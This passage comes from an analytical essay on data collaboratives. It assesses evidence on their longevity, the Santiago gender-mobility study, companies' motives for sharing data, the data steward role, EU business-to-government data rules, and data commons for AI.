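The best evidence on how long collaboratives last concerns closer partnerships. In *Designing data collaboratives’ governance dimensions for long-term stability*, Bartolomucci and Bartalucci (2024) started from an earlier version of the five clusters and excluded the two whose projects were temporary by design. They contacted 40 of the remaining 80 collaboratives, and 14 agreed to interviews. They added two that had shut down, Sidewalk Toronto and InBloom, which they studied through written material. Of the 16 cases, 13 were ongoing, two had ended and one, the Bendigo Data Coop in Australia, had suspended its work.

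The interviews covered seven aspects of governance: initial conditions, trust, incentives, formal agreements, intermediation, the business model and flexibility. Bartolomucci and Bartalucci counted a choice as good practice only if it came up in more than one case. Their main findings are:

- Start with a clear need and a small project. Civity, a data company, built a showcase that attracted more municipalities. A manager at InBloom, an American education data project, recalled the belief that "we have to go big". Bendigo struggled to find questions that all its partners thought were good ones.
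- Move trust from individuals to organizations. Personal relationships get a partnership going, but people leave. The T1D Index, a health project, found that a memorandum of understanding kept partners committed even though some of them changed presidents every year.
- Explain how the project will use data. Sidewalk Toronto, an urban development project, met strong opposition partly because nobody gave a straight answer about who would own the data from its sensors.
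- Use a neutral intermediary, ideally a nonprofit, with its own data skills.
- Find several sources of income. Nearly all the collaboratives began with a grant, and those that relied mainly on donations struggled to keep their partners committed.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Thirteen surviving projects and three failed ones are too few to separate the effects of different choices, and people who run a surviving project may not know why it survived. Most of the interviewees worked for intermediaries, often as directors or co-founders, and Bartolomucci and Bartalucci concede that this may exaggerate how much intermediaries matter. The case for nonprofit status is also weak. One collaborative called it a "badge of honor", and at InBloom people feared that for-profit interests would control school data, but neither shows that legal form determines which projects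 last.

The paper advises collaboratives to measure their social impact because doing so renews partners' motivation, but its own sample offers little support for this. All but one of the collaboratives interviewed were still running, though few had managed to measure their impact. Measuring impact may be a good idea for other reasons, but projects can evidently survive without it.

A stronger study would take every collaborative that began in a given year, record how each was set up at the time, and check some years later which ones were still running. The Explorer could be a starting point if the GovLab kept the failures on the list.

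### The Santiago study

In one data collaborative, the GovLab studied how women and men move around Santiago, Chile, with UNICEF, the ISI Foundation in Turin, Chile's Universidad del Desarrollo, the research arm of the phone company Telefónica and the satellite company DigitalGlobe. According to the GovLab's *Gender and Urban Mobility* (2017), the project was one of ten winners from more than 125 proposals in a competition run by Data2X, a UN Foundation initiative on gender data.

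In *Gender gaps in urban mobility*, Gauvin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2019) began with about 2.1 billion call records from May to July 2016. They kept customers who had one registered line, averaged at least one call a day, had an identifiable home location and visited more than two places. That left 418,624 people, 51% of them women. Each call placed its user in one of 726 cells of about one square kilometer.

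Over the three months, women visited 8.6 fewer cells than men on average. The number of cells accounting for at least 80% of a person's calls, a measure of their core locations, was 2.0 lower for women. Women's radius of gyration, roughly how far someone ranges from the center of their movements, was 1.1 km shorter. Gauvin and colleagues also calculated each person's entropy, S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of activity at location i. Entropy is high for people who divide their time evenly among many places and low for people who mostly stay in a few. It was 0.26 lower for women.

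The gender gap in mobility could partly reflect phone use, because women in the sample made fewer calls than men (4.7 a day against 5.2) and a phone that makes fewer calls is recorded in fewer places. Gauvin and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they looked only at people who averaged at least three calls a day, the gap in core locations grew to 2.7. When they deleted up to half of the men's calls, women's entropy was still lower. These checks are fairly convincing, although the researchers had no data on age and couldn't control for it.

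The sample also looks reasonably representative of the city as a whole. *When Proximity Falls Short* (2025), a later study of Santiago, puts Telefónica's share of the national market at 28–31% and cites earlier work in which the company's records correlated at 0.89 with the official travel survey. These figures are good evidence on overall flows, but they don't directly test the comparison between women and men.

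The study may not have measured how much people move. Gauvin and colleagues note that women make more trips with several stops, for errands and care. But the study counts two errands in the same square kilometer as one location, and it doesn't count a stop where no call was made. Data2X's *Gender Gaps in Urban Mobility* (2019), a brief on the results, reports that "women move less overall than men", but it would be safer to say that women's calls came from fewer places than men's.

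The gap in core locations was 1.7 in the wealthiest group and 2.5 in the poorest. Having a public transport stop near home was associated with 0.8 more core locations for women and 1.4 more for men. Neighborhoods with stops probably differ from those without them in other ways, so planners should not conclude from this that a new bus stop would help men more.

Gauvin and colleagues found no significant association between the gap and differences in education. But when the GovLab described the findings in an interview by Rabinovitch Blecker (2019), *The GovLab Shares Insights with Data2X on New Big Data for Gender Research*, it listed education as one of the contributors to the gap.

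Telefónica was careful with the data. It scrambled the phone numbers on its own premises, the analysis ran on its systems, and researchers outside Chile saw only aggregated results. But the company had sorted customers into income groups using the pay slips they provide when they sign up for a phone service. Few customers would expect their pay slips to be used in a study of gender and transport. The paper's ethics section discusses anonymization and aggregation at some length but doesn't mention asking subscribers for permission.

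There is no good evidence that the study changed policy. NYU Tandon's *How do women move around cities?* reported at the outset that the city would work with the collaborative. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Género y transporte* describes Chile's gender-equity policy for transport as the basis for future measures in Santiago, but that policy dates from March 2018, according to ALAMYS, the association of Latin American metros. That was more than a year before Gauvin and colleagues released their results. Asked in September 2019 what would come next, the GovLab described a planned research hub and didn't mention any changes to the city's transport.

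In 2023 Santiago's public transport authority had a program of safe, accessible stops designed with women in mind. OBGEM's *Experiencias y proyecciones sobre la inclusion de la perspectiva de genero* (2025) lists the program as good practice. The partners hoped to encourage measures like this, but the program could just as easily have come from the 2018 policy.

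## Who took up the idea, and what makes companies share

Telefónica made its phone records available for the Santiago study and risked objections from its customers. If the findings had improved the city's buses, passengers would have received most of the benefit. A company in this position needs a reason to take part. The GovLab acknowledged this in *Creating Public Value by Exchanging Data*, a slide guide on its Data Collaboratives website: "without the voluntary commitment of private companies, such partnerships are doomed to fail". The guide lists six motives for companies to share data.

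| Motive | What the company hopes to gain | The GovLab's example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Access to other organizations' data | Drug companies pool data in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership to find drug targets and avoid repeating each other's tests |
| Research and insights | New ideas from outside analysts, who often work for free | The Spanish bank BBVA let developers compete to build apps with its data |
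| Reputation | Publicity, customers and investors | Orbital Insight, which analyzes satellite images, worked with the World Bank on measuring poverty |
| Revenue | Payment for data | Telefónica sells aggregated phone data |
| Regulatory compliance | Further use of data it had to collect anyway | Apple, Google and others publish the workforce diversity figures they file with a US agency |
| Responsibility | A way to meet its social commitments | Nielsen gives food prices to the charity Feeding America |

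All six motives are plausible, but some of the examples are weak. The GovLab links Orbital Insight's poverty project to the $20 million the company raised from investors. But the same slides describe the company counting cars in parking lots to predict a retailer's earnings, which probably interested investors at least as much. The diversity figures are a poor example of compliance, because the law only requires companies to file them and doesn't explain why some also publish them.

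Revenue can also work against sharing, since a company that sells its data has a good reason not to give it away.

Verhulst wrote in 2023 that the case for sharing "cannot rest on altruism alone" and gave a longer list of nine motives, first published in 2021. The three additions are that outsiders may find errors in the data, that they can test an analysis by repeating it, and that socially useful projects help a company recruit and keep data scientists. The list still doesn't show how often any of these motives changes a company's decision.

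### What sharing costs

According to Hidalgo-Sanchis and Verhulst (2019), in *The promises — and challenges — of data collaboratives for the SDGs*, companies fear that competitors might learn about their business, regulators might fine them, and customers might suspect governments of using the data for surveillance. Companies often don't state these reservations, so a partner may never find out why negotiations stalled. Even a willing company has to prepare and anonymize the data, coordinate with its partners and draw up legal agreements.

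Some of these fears are well founded. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Business-to-Government Data Sharing (2020) gives two examples in *Towards a European strategy on business-to-government data sharing for the public interest*. The Commission's research center once tried to buy data on cross-border deliveries from parcel companies, and several refused because they thought the Commission might use it to regulate them. Companies that share data to improve their reputation can also damage it. In 2019, Spain's national statistics office worked with three mobile operators to study how people moved around the country. The office received no personal data, according to the expert group, but press coverage left people worried that someone was sharing their real-time location without their consent.

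The economic problem is that a company often can't earn anything from the benefits its data brings to others. The expert group correctly reasoned that society has an interest in making the exchange happen if those benefits exceed the company's costs, but someone still has to pay those costs.

Data Collaboratives describes the GovLab's project Contracts for Data Collaboration, a shared library of clauses from existing agreements, which partners can use instead of drafting every contract from scratch. The library should help companies that already want to share data, but it gives other companies no new reason to do so.

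### The data steward

The GovLab's main remedy is the data steward, a person or team inside an organization responsible for finding and managing public-interest uses of its data. The Hewlett Foundation, a US charitable foundation, helped fund the idea's development. Its *National Center for Civic Innovation* (2017) records a two-year grant of $600,000 to the GovLab through a fiscal sponsor, an organization that receives grants on the GovLab's behalf. The grant was meant to make the sharing of private data more lasting and to develop frameworks for weighing its risks and benefits.

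In May 2018 the lab held a kick-off event in San Francisco with representatives of LinkedIn, Facebook, Uber and other companies. According to an account in The Living Library, the lab wanted to fix a weakness in data partnerships, which were generally one-off arrangements and tended to dissolve when their champions changed jobs. If sharing data were part of somebody's official role, a partnership could survive a change of staff. Later that month the lab opened a website for stewards, as it announced in *Data Stewards* (2018).

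Verhulst, Zahuranec and colleagues (2020), in *Wanted*, set out the job in detail. A steward has five tasks:

- Find and vet partners, and ask the people affected which questions matter to them.
- Get the company's legal, technical, marketing and other teams to agree.
- Audit the company's data for its possible public value and its risks.
- Communicate the results.
- Make a business case for continuing the project after the pilot.

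The steward is also supposed to make sure that somebody acts on the findings, which would have been useful in Santiago.

Verhulst and colleagues doubt that anyone but a senior executive could do all this. Without a steward, they note, the work falls to as many as nine executives, from the general counsel to the director of communications. They compare the steward to the chief sustainability officer, a post that companies began to create in the 2000s. Many companies already have a chief data officer, but Verhulst (2025) argues in *Data Stewardship Decoded* that this is a different job. The chief data officer makes data useful inside the company, while the steward works with outsiders.

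The argument for creating the post is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the GovLab suggests. Verhulst and colleagues write that, based on research into hundreds of data collaboratives, having such a person or team seems to determine success more than anything else. They would need to compare successes with failures to know that, and the GovLab's collection leaves out the failures. Nearly every successful partnership must have had someone inside the company pushing for it, but many of the failures probably did too.

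The job also contains a conflict of interest. A steward has to promote the reuse of data and protect the people described in it, while working for the company that holds it. In 2025 Verhulst gave stewards a role in establishing a social license for reuse. An employee whose career depends on launching projects is poorly placed to judge whether the public has accepted them, so it would be safer to give that decision to someone else.

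Plans for a professional network have moved slowly. In March 2020 Verhulst promised to design one within 120 days, with people from Telefónica, Mastercard, BBVA, Roche and other organizations, according to the European Commission's *Pledge* (2020). Five years later he was still calling for a professional association. He also conceded that "data stewardship" was ambiguous, because people use it to mean a set of skills, a job, an intermediary organization or a list of principles.

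Training has gone better. The courses that the GovLab runs with The Data Tank, which Verhulst also co-founded, had more than 160 alumni by July 2025. The number of alumni who now have the authority to approve a data partnership would be more informative.

### Funders, publishers and adopters

Many well-known institutions appear in the GovLab's publications, but most of the evidence shows only that they paid for the lab's work or published with it. An institution can do either without adopting the concept in its own policy.

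Hewlett is the clearest example of a funder taking up the idea. Facebook also supported a GovLab report on the public value of social media data, which recommended data collaboratives as the most promising approach. Facebook holds a great deal of that data, so its support is weak evidence that the idea had persuaded anyone without a stake in it.

UNICEF has been a closer partner. It took part in the Santiago project, and in 2019 it and the GovLab published a report on responsible data for children. Verhulst also chairs the Data for Children Collaborative with UNICEF, a body whose name closely resembles the GovLab's term. These working relationships don't show that UNICEF made data collaboratives part of its general policy.

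The OECD published Verhulst's chapter in its *Development Co-operation Report* in 2021. In it, Verhulst urges development agencies to support data reuse, train data stewards and help countries write better rules. The chapter appears under his own name, so its recommendations are his and do not commit the OECD. He also acknowledges that data collaboration "is not yet widespread", particularly in low- and middle-income countries.

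The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) went further and produced a guide with the GovLab, *Facilitating Data Flows through Data Collaboratives* (Kalkar and González Alarcón, 2023), which Verhulst co-edited. It draws on a November 2022 event with officials and private-sector experts. The guide gives governments seven recommendations, including clear rules, trained stewards and a social license. It gives practitioners five steps: define the problem, find out who has the data, establish why reusing it would be valuable, choose a suitable model, and plan how to measure the impact. This order is sensible because it starts with a problem instead of a dataset. But the bank states that the opinions are the authors' own, so even this guide isn't official IDB policy.

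The guide also uses the concept more loosely. In the prologue, Roberto de Michele, who headed the IDB division for citizen services, writes that data collaboratives are "also called data trusts or data spaces". Verhulst's 2026 paper treats trusts and spaces as separate models for different problems, so someone who equates them could easily choose the wrong one.

The guide's health examples are just as broad. They include a British scheme that gives outside researchers access to National Health Service data, and a cooperative whose members share their own health records. Neither involves a company opening its data to a partner. Another example, a five-year program in which two foundations and three universities built up data science on campus, is hardly a data-sharing partnership.

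In his testimony *Leveraging and Sharing Data for Urban Flourishing*, Verhulst (2019) told a New York City Council committee that the city should take the lead in testing data collaboratives. He recommended a survey of privately held data about the city, a local network of data stewards and an award for the best stewards. He also pointed out that government officials are more likely to get into trouble for sharing too much data than for sharing too little. The city worked with the GovLab on a study of data and economic development in Downtown Brooklyn, but neither that study nor the testimony shows that the city adopted his proposals.

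None of these cases involves a government using "data collaborative" in a strategy or program. Some governments may do so, but the GovLab's clearest influence on public policy has been through the data steward role. Verhulst reports that New Zealand's government and the UN Statistics Division have been defining the role for themselves. Even that influence is hard to measure, because "data steward" was already a common term for someone who manages an organization's data internally. The European Union has legislated on access to company data, but under the name "business-to-government data sharing".

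### The European alternative

The EU's approach relies partly on compelling companies to share data. The Commission set up its expert group in November 2018 and chaired it. Verhulst was one of the group's 23 members, along with a co-founder of Flowminder and employees of several large companies, including Telefónica, Mastercard and BBVA.

The expert group recommended that data stewards "become a recognised function" in companies and public bodies, and that the EU encourage a network of them. Verhulst and colleagues quoted this recommendation in 2020 as a sign that "other actors agree" with the GovLab. This support is not very independent, because Verhulst was in the group and its account of a steward's five functions cites a 2018 article by him. Still, the other members accepted the idea, and many of them worked for organizations that would have to create the post.

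The group went well beyond the voluntary model. It warned that without legal obligations, companies might refuse to share or do so only on their own terms, and it asked the Commission to explore an EU law. Its illustrations showed how the terms could vary:

- For disaster relief, companies would have to share data for free.
- For climate change, they would have to share it but could charge the marginal cost.
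- For urban planning, they would have to share it for a negotiated payment.
- For tourism, sharing would be voluntary.

Officials would weigh the likely benefits and harms, the urgency, the harm of not using the data, and whether they could reasonably get it another way. The duty would cover only data companies had already collected, and governments couldn't use it for law enforcement against companies or individuals.

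The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, contains a narrower version of this. *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* (Verhulst, 2025) explains that a public body can demand data from a company if it has one of two kinds of "exceptional need". The first is a public emergency, such as a natural disaster or health crisis. The body can request personal data only in this case, and the company must anonymize or pseudonymize it by removing or replacing the details that identify people. The second is a task that the law gives the public body, such as producing official statistics. For this it can request only non-personal data, and it must first try every other means of getting it, including offering to buy it at the market rate.

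The second ground may not last. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law (Frankfurt School, 2026). It would allow compulsory access only for public emergencies and recovery from them. Small companies could ask for compensation, while larger ones would still have to provide the data for free. According to Verhulst, the Commission expects the change to save €20 million. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticized the restriction to emergencies and said the access rules lack "a clear purpose".

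The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council then had to negotiate with the European Parliament. EU leaders had asked for a deal on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026. The existing rules continue to apply until an amendment takes effect.

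### Should sharing be voluntary?

The best argument for compulsion is that voluntary sharing leaves out companies with something to lose, such as the parcel companies that refused the Commission's request. A regulator may most need data from the firms that fear regulation. Voluntary data can also be unrepresentative if only some companies in a market provide it. A legal duty applies to competitors equally, so no company has to worry that it alone is giving something away. It also spares officials from negotiating a new contract every time, and they can plan around a supply of data that won't end when a manager leaves.

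A company that wants a project to succeed can contribute more than a dataset. Its staff know how the company collected the data and what is wrong with it, and they may suggest a use that no official had thought of. A company responding to a legal demand has little reason to do more than the minimum. Compulsion also gives governments another way to get records about people's lives, although the Data Act limits this for personal data. Voluntary sharing doesn't solve that problem, since the people in the records usually haven't agreed to it either.

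Verhulst plausibly argues that long-term work such as transport planning and climate modeling needs steady voluntary cooperation, and that handling emergency requests well would help companies build the necessary trust. He overstates the case when he calls a data steward "the only mechanism" that can make compliance with the emergency rules work, since a company's lawyers and engineers could probably handle an occasional request without one.

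The Omnibus would keep compulsory sharing only for emergencies, when companies are already most willing to help. The expert group observed that several companies routinely give data away after disasters, and the GovLab's collection contains many such cases. Sharing data in an emergency is good for a company's reputation and is needed only for a limited time. Official statistics need the same data year after year and bring very little publicity, so companies have much less reason to volunteer it. Emergency powers still have a purpose, because even a short delay can lead to deaths. But a government that could compel sharing for only one of these purposes would probably gain more data by choosing statistics.

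### From company data to data commons

A more recent GovLab collection, a repository of 60 data commons for generative AI, no longer centers on company data. The GovLab's analysis of the repository, *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025), defines data commons as "collectively governed data ecosystems" and covers those that can supply data for developing AI.

About a third of the 60 projects preserve culture, language and knowledge. Others hold medical images for cancer research, national statistics, or data on transport and the environment. Most contain text, which large language models need for training. Almost 40% are meant to support AI development worldwide, while 21 focus on countries in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Only 13 were created specifically to advance AI, and some of the others date from the 2000s and were later adapted for it. The GovLab searched in English and acknowledges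 that it probably missed projects in countries that mostly use other languages, which is a serious gap in a collection with so much focus on preserving languages.

Verhulst counts data commons as a form of data collaborative, but a commons doesn't require a company's data or partners from different sectors. For example, a language community could build one from its own recordings and govern it without outside partners.

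A commons for AI can also reverse who benefits. Communities and public institutions may provide the data, and the users may include companies that build AI systems. The GovLab's six motives explain why a company might share data, but they do little to explain why a language community should, or what it ought to get in return.

Collective governance would be the natural way to settle those terms. The GovLab counts the commons by region, subject and type of data, but not by who makes the decisions or whether contributors can refuse a use. Its analysis therefore doesn't show how much control contributors have.
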